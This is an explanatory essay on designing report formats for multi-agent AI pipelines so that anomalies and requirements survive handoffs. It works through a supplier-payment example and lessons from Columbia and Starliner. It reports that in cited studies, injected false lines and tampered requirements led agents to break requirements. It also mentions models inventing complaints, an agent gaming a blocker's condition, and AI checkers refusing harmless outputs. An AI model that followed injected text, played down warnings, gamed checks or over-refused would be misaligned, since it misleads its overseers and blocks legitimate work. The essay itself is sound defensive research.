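Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, had agents extract the requirements themselves. An orchestrator read a request with several mandatory requirements and wrote a handoff for two workers and a third agent that merged their proposals. With Qwen3-8B and a free-text handoff, the final decision broke a requirement in 62.5% of tasks. The rate rose to 75% when another agent first cut the handoff to 120 words. With a JSON handoff, the rate was 56.2% both with and without the cut. These results fit the idea that JSON fields help requirements survive shortening, but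 the free-text increase was only 6 of 48 tasks and could be chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried a stricter format, in which the orchestrator copied each requirement word for word and added a rule that software could check. Qwen3-8B's violations fell to 14.6%, mainly because the software rejected bad decisions and the system then did nothing. A stronger model, gpt-oss-20b, broke a requirement in one of 36 tasks with ordinary JSON. With the stricter format it did so in four tasks, because the software enforced requirements that the orchestrator had extracted wrongly. In another eight tasks the orchestrator failed to produce a usable list. A demanding format can evidently cause failures when the model filling it in would have managed with a simpler one.

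*Governance Decay* suggests keeping important rules outside the summary so that no agent can shorten them. This should work well for a blocker that somebody has already stated, but it can't protect an unstated limit, a case the paper excludes.

Unexplained anomalies are the hardest case. Liu tried several formats for the notes on the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol had lost most. One was a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, close to what a careful designer might choose for reports between agents. Sol scored 1.57 with the ledger and 1.65 with ordinary notes of the same length. Liu also allowed notes of up to 1,500 characters. Sol scored 3.49 when asked to mark which rules it had verified and record observations it could not explain, and 3.83 when it could write what it liked. Extra space helped far more than extra headings, and access to the full record raised the score to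 3.47 even with notes of 300 characters.

A fixed structure is therefore most useful once an agent understands a warning well enough to say what must not happen and until when. Later agents can then copy the field unchanged, and the receiving agent or program can have a rule for obeying it. The warning still loses its force if its only field is one the receiver treats as a remark, or if each agent rewrites the field in its own words. Before anyone knows what an anomaly means, a field can hold little more than a note that something looked odd, and the next agent will often need the original observations to interpret it.

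## Designing and testing a format that keeps anomalies prominent

An invented example shows how a designer might use these findings. A company pays its suppliers once a month. Before the December payments, an orchestrator asks a worker agent to check that the items on each of 50,000 invoices add up to the invoice's total. They all do, but the worker also finds that 412 invoices don't list a currency. The worker doesn't know that the payment software treats a missing currency as US dollars. The software would pay a million dollars on an invoice for 1,000,000 yen, which is worth several thousand dollars.

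The worker has to report with `pass` or `fail`, a count, and a summary of at most 120 characters. It writes:

```json
{"result": "pass", "count": 50000, "summary": "All 50,000 invoices checked. Line items match totals. Some records have minor gaps."}
```

Everything here is true except perhaps the word "minor". The orchestrator sees `pass` and releases the payments.

The length limit is only partly to blame. The sentence "412 of 50,000 invoices have no currency; do not pay them until someone finds out why" takes 85 characters with its full stop, so the warning would have fitted. But the worker also had to report on the check it was given, and nothing in the format encouraged it to put an unrequested finding first. Even a summary that opened with the warning would not have stopped the payments if the orchestrator acted only on `result`.

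### Adding one element at a time

The designer could start by adding an `anomalies` list before the verdict. The list gives the worker a place for findings that nobody requested, so it is less likely to leave out the missing currencies after noticing them. Because the list comes first, the worker will also have the 412 invoices in front of it when it chooses a verdict.

The worker must be able to leave the list empty, or it will have to invent something. But an empty list, like the empty `notes` field in the backup example, could also mean that the worker never looked. A short `looked_at` field makes the worker state what it examined, much as doctors using I-PASS had to state that they expected no trouble. If a worker writes "line totals only", the reader knows nobody has checked the currencies.

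Adding `inconclusive` to the verdicts gives the worker a useful alternative to `pass` and `fail` only if the designer also changes the question. If the verdict answers "do the totals add up?", the right verdict is still `pass`. It should answer "is this batch ready to pay?", because the orchestrator will interpret it that way. A designer can't assume that a model will use the new value. Usman found that GPT-5.5 reliably used escape values, but most of the open-weight models almost never did.

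The worker should describe each anomaly in free text, because the format's designer can't anticipate every useful detail. For example, it might write that all 412 invoices with no currency came from the Osaka office, which suggests that the currency is yen and that something is wrong with that office's data. A closed list of anomaly types, such as "missing value" and "duplicate", would make the entries easier to sort but would leave out the office.

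Recording both `observed` and `expected` counts helps keep later readers from mistaking a large anomaly for a small one. Suppose that in November only 3 of 49,200 invoices lacked a currency. At that rate, the December batch should also have about 3, so its 412 are roughly 135 times the expected number. A report that gave only their share of the batch, 0.8%, would make them sound harmless. Boeing's slide gave both volumes of foam but left readers to work out that one was 640 times the other. If a report stores the two numbers in separate fields, software can calculate the ratio.

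The worker also needs a `basis` field to explain where the expected number came from. It can fill in `expected` only if the orchestrator supplies November's figure or lets the worker look it up. If nobody knows what is normal, `expected` should be `null`. Ratios are unreliable for very small counts. If the expected count is 0.1, two or more cases will turn up by chance about once in 200 checks, so a worker that checks hundreds of such counts will often find one that is at least 20 times the expected number by chance.

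The next three fields are meant to keep the warning from being weakened as it is passed along. `blocks` names the action that must wait, `until` gives the condition for going ahead, and `owner` names the person who can decide whether the condition has been met. `blocks` can safely be a closed list because the designer knows what the software can do, even without knowing what might go wrong.

The stop label matters most for safety. When Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs but left out that label, executors still took the forbidden action in 7% of runs, compared with none when any one of the other parts was missing. The condition and the owner matter because, if nobody knows how to lift a blocker, the suppliers may never be paid, or somebody will find a way around it. The schema omits Sun and colleagues' fourth part, a fallback, for brevity. The owner can decide whether to pay the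 other 49,588 invoices in the meantime.

The last element is a link to the raw record, which serves the same purpose as the technical report Tufte wanted engineers to write instead of relying on slides. The link should lead to the invoice numbers, the worker's log and the query that found the blanks, because another summary would have the same gaps as the report. The designer also has to make sure the record still exists after the worker finishes.

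### The finished schema and report

With all these elements, the schema looks like this:

```json
{"type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
 "required": ["looked_at", "anomalies", "verdict", "summary", "record"],
 "properties": {
  "looked_at": {"type": "string"},
  "anomalies": {"type": "array", "items": {
    "type": "object", "additionalProperties": false,
    "required": ["what", "observed", "expected", "basis", "blocks", "until", "owner"],
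    "properties": {
     "what":     {"type": "string"},
     "observed": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
     "expected": {"type": ["number", "null"]},
     "basis":    {"type": "string"},
     "blocks":   {"enum": ["pay_batch", "nothing"]},
     "until":    {"type": "string"},
     "owner":    {"type": "string"}
    }}},
  "verdict": {"enum": ["pass", "fail", "inconclusive"]},
  "summary": {"type": "string"},
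  "record":  {"type": "string"}
 }}
```

The worker could then report:

```json
{"looked_at": "Totals and blank fields on all 50,000 invoices.",
 "anomalies": [{
   "what": "412 invoices have no currency. All are from the Osaka office.",
   "observed": 412,
   "expected": 3,
   "basis": "3 of 49,200 invoices in November.",
   "blocks": "pay_batch",
   "until": "Someone has found out why and added the right currencies.",
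   "owner": "Head of accounts payable"}],
 "verdict": "inconclusive",
 "summary": "All totals add up, but 412 invoices have no currency. Do not pay the batch yet.",
 "record": "runs/2026-12/invoice-check/"}
```

The schema can't guarantee a report this good, because a worker could write "minor gaps" under `what` and `nothing` under `blocks` and still produce a valid report. The schema also allows a `pass` with an open blocker, so the receiving program should reject that combination. Since field order has no meaning in JSON, the designer has to check that the model writes the anomalies before the verdict.

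The new format has twelve fields instead of three. Fan's experiments suggest that a weaker model might reason worse when it must fill in that many, so a designer should remove any field that no reader or program uses.

### Rules for the orchestrator

The orchestrator could still lose anomalies by shortening this report, so the first rule is to pass on every anomaly unaltered. An ordinary program can do this better than a language model, by copying the workers' `anomalies` lists into the next handoff. If forty workers report the same problem, the program can group the entries, as long as it keeps the originals. If the orchestrator rates an anomaly as unimportant, it can put that rating in a separate comment.

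The second rule is to write every summary from the original reports and records. An agent that summarises another agent's summary can't restore what the first one left out. In Liu's games, writing from the full record recovered most of the loss for the two stronger models. This takes more work, because somebody has to read the record each time.

Under the third rule, software stops the work while a blocker is open. If any entry's `blocks` value is `pay_batch`, the payment program pays nothing until the owner lifts the blocker through their own account. If the orchestrator could record the approval itself, a mistaken summary might be enough to release the payments.

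The program should treat a missing report as a blocker too. Suppose 50 workers check 1,000 invoices each and one crashes. The other 49 reports may be fine, but the crashed worker's 1,000 invoices remain unchecked. The program will detect this only if it checks that all 50 reports have arrived.

### Exact quotations and checkable conditions

Chen and colleagues tested rules much like these in *Signed but Not Safe* (November 2026), but applied them to the requirements an orchestrator sends to its workers. They wrote 48 artificial requests about IT access, finance approval and new vendors. Each request had three settings to choose, two mandatory requirements, some preferences and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule.

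The strictest format used exact quotations and checkable conditions, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. The software deleted any item whose quotation did not appear in the request. It then added a digital signature to reveal any later change, and compared the final decision with every condition. If the decision failed any condition, the agents had one chance to correct it, and the system took no action if it failed again.

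The signature protected the requirements in transit. When a program deliberately altered a requirement on its way to the workers, Qwen3-8B's final decisions broke one of the original requirements in 91.7% of tasks with ordinary JSON. With an unsigned list of quotations and conditions, the figure was 79.2%, because the software checked decisions against the altered condition. With a signed list it was zero, because the software rejected the altered lists and the system took no action. This follows from how signatures work, but it shows that software can enforce a rule to copy something unaltered. Where nobody is tampering on purpose, comparing the copy with the original should be enough.

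Software was also better than an AI model at checking decisions. The software caught 78.7% of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, while the AI checker caught 59.0%. The AI checker's false-alarm rate on 28 correct decisions was also 43 percentage points higher. Chen and colleagues did not try a stronger model or a better prompt for the AI checker, either of which might have narrowed the gap.

The software prevented many bad decisions, but the stricter format did not help Qwen3-8B make better ones. Without tampering, the system reached a correct decision in 43.8% of tasks, the same as with ordinary JSON. When the researchers supplied a correct list of requirements, violations fell to zero and correct decisions rose to 60.4%, so much of the remaining errors came from the orchestrator misreading the request.

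Its most common mistake was to treat a preference as a requirement, which accounted for 54 of the 139 items that the software accepted in one set of runs. All 54 had passed the quotation check, so they were quoted correctly but given the wrong status. A worker could make the opposite mistake with the invoices by describing the missing currencies accurately but writing that they block `nothing`.

Chen and colleagues also added one false line to the request before the orchestrator read it, such as a line withdrawing a requirement. With the signed format, violations rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma-4-12b. The signature did not help because the orchestrator had signed an already incorrect list.

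They then designed another check that mainly looked for words such as "must" in the request and refused to continue if the list did not cover the sentences containing them. On the recorded runs, it would have prevented every violation in the runs with a false line. It would also have refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Of the 22 refusals for Qwen3-8B, 7 would have prevented a violation, 11 concerned tasks in which the system had failed to act anyway, and only 4 would have blocked a correct decision. The researchers warn that these results are a best case, because they took some of the check's word lists from the same templates as the false lines.

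A similar check on the invoices could count the blanks in every column and reject a report that did not mention an unusual number of them. But anomalies are harder to protect than requirements, because a requirement is already written in the request, while a worker has to discover an anomaly. A check on quotations cannot reveal an observation that nobody wrote down.

Checkable conditions have another weakness when the cause is unknown. The designer could replace the `until` text with a rule that lifts the blocker once every invoice has a currency. An agent could then satisfy the rule by entering US dollars on all 412 invoices, which is the mistake the blocker was meant to prevent. A person still has to find out why the currencies were missing.

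### Who decides what counts as an anomaly

In this design the worker decides what to list and what to block. This may be a mistake, since the worker doesn't know how the payment software handles blanks, but an orchestrator told to pay the suppliers by Friday has a reason to play the problem down. The shuttle program had a similar conflict of interest. The managers who decided not to classify the STS-112 foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly were also responsible for the launch schedule.

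The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving such decisions to an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would "decide what is and is not an anomalous event", run the systems for reporting hazards, look for trends and confirm independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. Only it could excuse a project from a technical standard. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

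A team of agents could have an equivalent, such as a person or another agent that sees the anomalies and the raw record but has no deadline. Only this reviewer could change `pay_batch` to `nothing`. That might be excessive for a few hundred invoices, but it would make sense before an irreversible action such as deleting the only copy of a database.

NASA's later procedure for formal dissent covers the next step, when somebody objects to a decision. The rules for space flight projects that set it out (NASA, 2024) were due to expire in December 2025. A team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or raise a formal dissent, which goes at least two levels of management above the original decision. If there is time, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on, both positions and the reasons for them, and a representative of each side has to approve it.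 Managers record their decision and send it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

According to NASA's slide deck *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023), specialists in engineering, safety and health, known as technical authorities, guide dissents through this process. They have their own chain of command outside the project.

The joint document is the part most relevant to report formats, because it prevents people who disagree with a warning from rewording it on their own. An orchestrator could apply the same principle by sending its summary back to the worker and asking whether it preserves the meaning of the anomaly the worker reported. This would resemble the last step of I-PASS.

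It is unclear how much the procedure would have helped Columbia. Rodney Rocha could have used it to challenge the refusal of pictures, and it might have suited him better than the e-mail he never sent. But the engineers agreed that the shuttle was probably safe, so they might not have dissented from that conclusion. Their doubts about Crater were a caveat to it, and a report has to include such caveats alongside the conclusion even when nobody objects to it.

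A formal dissent also doesn't stop the work. When a technical authority and a project manager disagree, the manager may proceed "at risk" while the two look for a solution, as long as more senior people know. A software blocker does stop the work, which is useful if the agents are likely to ignore a warning but causes needless delay if the warning is wrong.

A dissent procedure also works only if people are willing to use it. In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft lost the ability to manoeuvre while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. The crew regained control and docked, and NASA later brought the spacecraft home empty. In February 2026, NASA released an investigation report that found "leadership missteps" and "cultural breakdowns" as well as hardware failures.

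According to SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure*, people saw leaders at NASA's commercial crew program and Boeing as dismissive of dissenting views, and overlapping roles made it unclear who could make decisions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* describes yelling in meetings and quotes one witness who called it "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in". NASA already had its formal dissent procedure, but it evidently didn't convince people that managers would listen.

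NASA was also late to apply the official label, declaring the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, 20 months after launch. But managers had already acted on the problem by deciding not to let the astronauts return in the spacecraft. In the same month as the Starliner report, a safety panel stressed that NASA should keep its technical authority strong and independent as it relies more on private companies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

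### The cost of extra flags

A compulsory anomaly field may encourage workers to invent anomalies. When Usman's form required a minimum number of complaints, GPT-5.5 made some up for 3 of 20 support tickets. The invoice schema allows an empty list for this reason, but a worker might still report trivial things because the field is there. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Even a small rate of false flags adds up when real anomalies are rare. Suppose workers file 1,000 reports, and 10 of them concern a batch with a real anomaly. The workers flag 90% of those 10, and they wrongly flag 5% of the other 990:

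- True flags: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False flags: 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50
- Share of flags that are real: 9 ÷ 58.5, or about 15%

A reader would have to investigate six or seven flags to find each real anomaly. Investigating all the flags, at ten minutes each, would take almost ten hours. A reader with time for only 20 flags, picked at random, would find about 3 of the 10 real anomalies.

In this example, reducing false flags would help more than detecting more anomalies. Perfect detection would add one true flag. Cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would remove about 40 false ones, and nearly half of the remaining flags would be real. A second reviewer who kept 90% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones could have a similar effect. That would leave about 8 true and 5 false flags, but the reviewer would miss roughly one more anomaly.

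The 5% figure is invented, and real rates may be much higher. Chen and colleagues' extra check refused 11% to 46% of ordinary requests, although some of those refusals were correct. They also cite a study in which an AI judge blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs.

People who receive many unnecessary warnings may respond more slowly or stop reading them, which is called alarm fatigue. The shuttle program probably had a similar problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found more than 5,000 items on NASA's list of critical parts. NASA had granted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board called a system of this size "exceedingly difficult to manage".

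The shuttle's heat protection was on that list, and NASA also had a hazard report about debris strikes. The danger that destroyed Columbia was therefore permanently flagged, but nobody found the flag useful when it mattered. This suggests that adding one more flag to a long list may achieve very little, though it is not clean evidence of alarm fatigue, because the safety staff also lacked resources and the hazard report was poor.

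Designers can reduce the problem by separating what workers record from what interrupts a reader. In the invoice system, an anomaly that blocks an action could go to its owner immediately. The others could go into a list sorted by distance from the expected number, and somebody could read the top and a random sample of the rest. The system should still store every anomaly, so that it does not hide a trend the way NASA's problem database did.

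### Which parts have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested several of these elements separately, but nobody has tested the whole design.

| Part of the design | Evidence | Still inference |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies before the verdict | Fan found that models are more accurate if they can reason before answering | They will also report more anomalies |
| `inconclusive` | Usman found that some models use an escape value when evidence is missing | They will use one when an extra fact casts doubt on a pass |
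| Free text | GPT-5.5 put honest disclaimers in a free-text field in Usman's tests | Workers will use it for unexpected findings, and readers will act on them |
| `looked_at`, `observed`, `expected` and `basis` | No direct test; the Columbia accident and I-PASS suggest them | They will help at all |
| `blocks`, `until` and `owner` | Sun and colleagues found that a stop label prevented forbidden actions in artificial tasks | Workers will know what to block |
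| Link to the raw record | Liu's agents did better with notes written from the full record | Agents will open the link |
| Unaltered copies and software stops | Chen and colleagues tested both on requirements sent to workers | They will work as well for anomalies sent back |
| Independent reviewer | No test with agents; the Board recommended one for people | The benefit will justify the delay |

The fields for the expected number are the easiest to add, but the evidence for them is among the weakest. "135 times the usual number" seems clearly harder to ignore than "some records", but an instruction not to guess would also have seemed hard to ignore, and some of Usman's models guessed anyway.

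### A planted-anomaly test

Researchers could test formats directly by planting known anomalies in the workers' material and changing only the report format. They could put one anomaly in each of 200 batches of invoices, such as missing currencies or a supplier whose bank details changed overnight. Every format would be tested with the same batches, model and task. Usman's experiment is a good example to follow here because it kept the input and the question constant.

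The test should compare the original three fields, the full schema, versions of the schema that each leave out one element, and a prose report whose prompt asks for the same information as the schema. If the prose report did as well as the full schema, the benefit would come from the questions and not from JSON.

The researchers would then follow each anomaly through the system. Suppose one format gave these results:

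| Stage | What the researchers look for | Survival at this stage | Anomalies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | One anomaly in each batch | | 200 |
| Noticing | The worker's notes mention it | 90% | 180 |
| Recording | The worker's report includes it | 80% | 144 |
| Relaying | The next handoff includes it and what it blocks | 70% | 101 |

The overall survival rate is 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.504, so about half of the anomalies are lost, although no single stage loses more than 30% of those that reach it. Each rate is the share of anomalies surviving a stage among those that survived the previous one, so multiplying the rates is valid even if the stages affect one another.

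The designer can also use the separate rates to decide what to fix. If every noticed anomaly got into the report, overall survival would rise to 63%. If every recorded anomaly survived the next handoff, it would rise to 72%. Better noticing could raise it to 56% at most.

The researchers should record separately whether the system stopped the payment, because a damaged handoff can still end safely, as it did in some of Sun and colleagues' tests.

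Noticing is the hardest stage to measure, because a model may not write down everything it notices. After the worker reports, the researchers could ask a copy of it whether anything in the data looked odd. If the copy mentions the currencies, the worker had enough information to report them. But the question may prompt the copy to look again, so this method could overstate how much the worker noticed.

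Every batch also needs a copy without the planted anomaly. Otherwise a format that made workers flag everything would get a perfect score. Designers could also use the copies to measure the rate of false flags, replacing the invented 5%.

Different people should design the format and plant the anomalies used to test it. Chen and colleagues' extra check did so well partly because its word lists came from the attacks it had to catch. A designer who knew that currencies would be missing could add a `currency` field, and the test would then not measure how the format handles anomalies its designer didn't expect.

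Two hundred batches would be enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 90 anomalies per format to detect a rise in survival from 50% to 70%, and nearly 400 to detect a rise to 60%. Testing every format on the same batches could reduce those numbers.

A company that adopted the winning format would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the task. A good result on invoices may not carry over to backups, just as Sonnet 4.6's honesty in Usman's tests varied with the subject.
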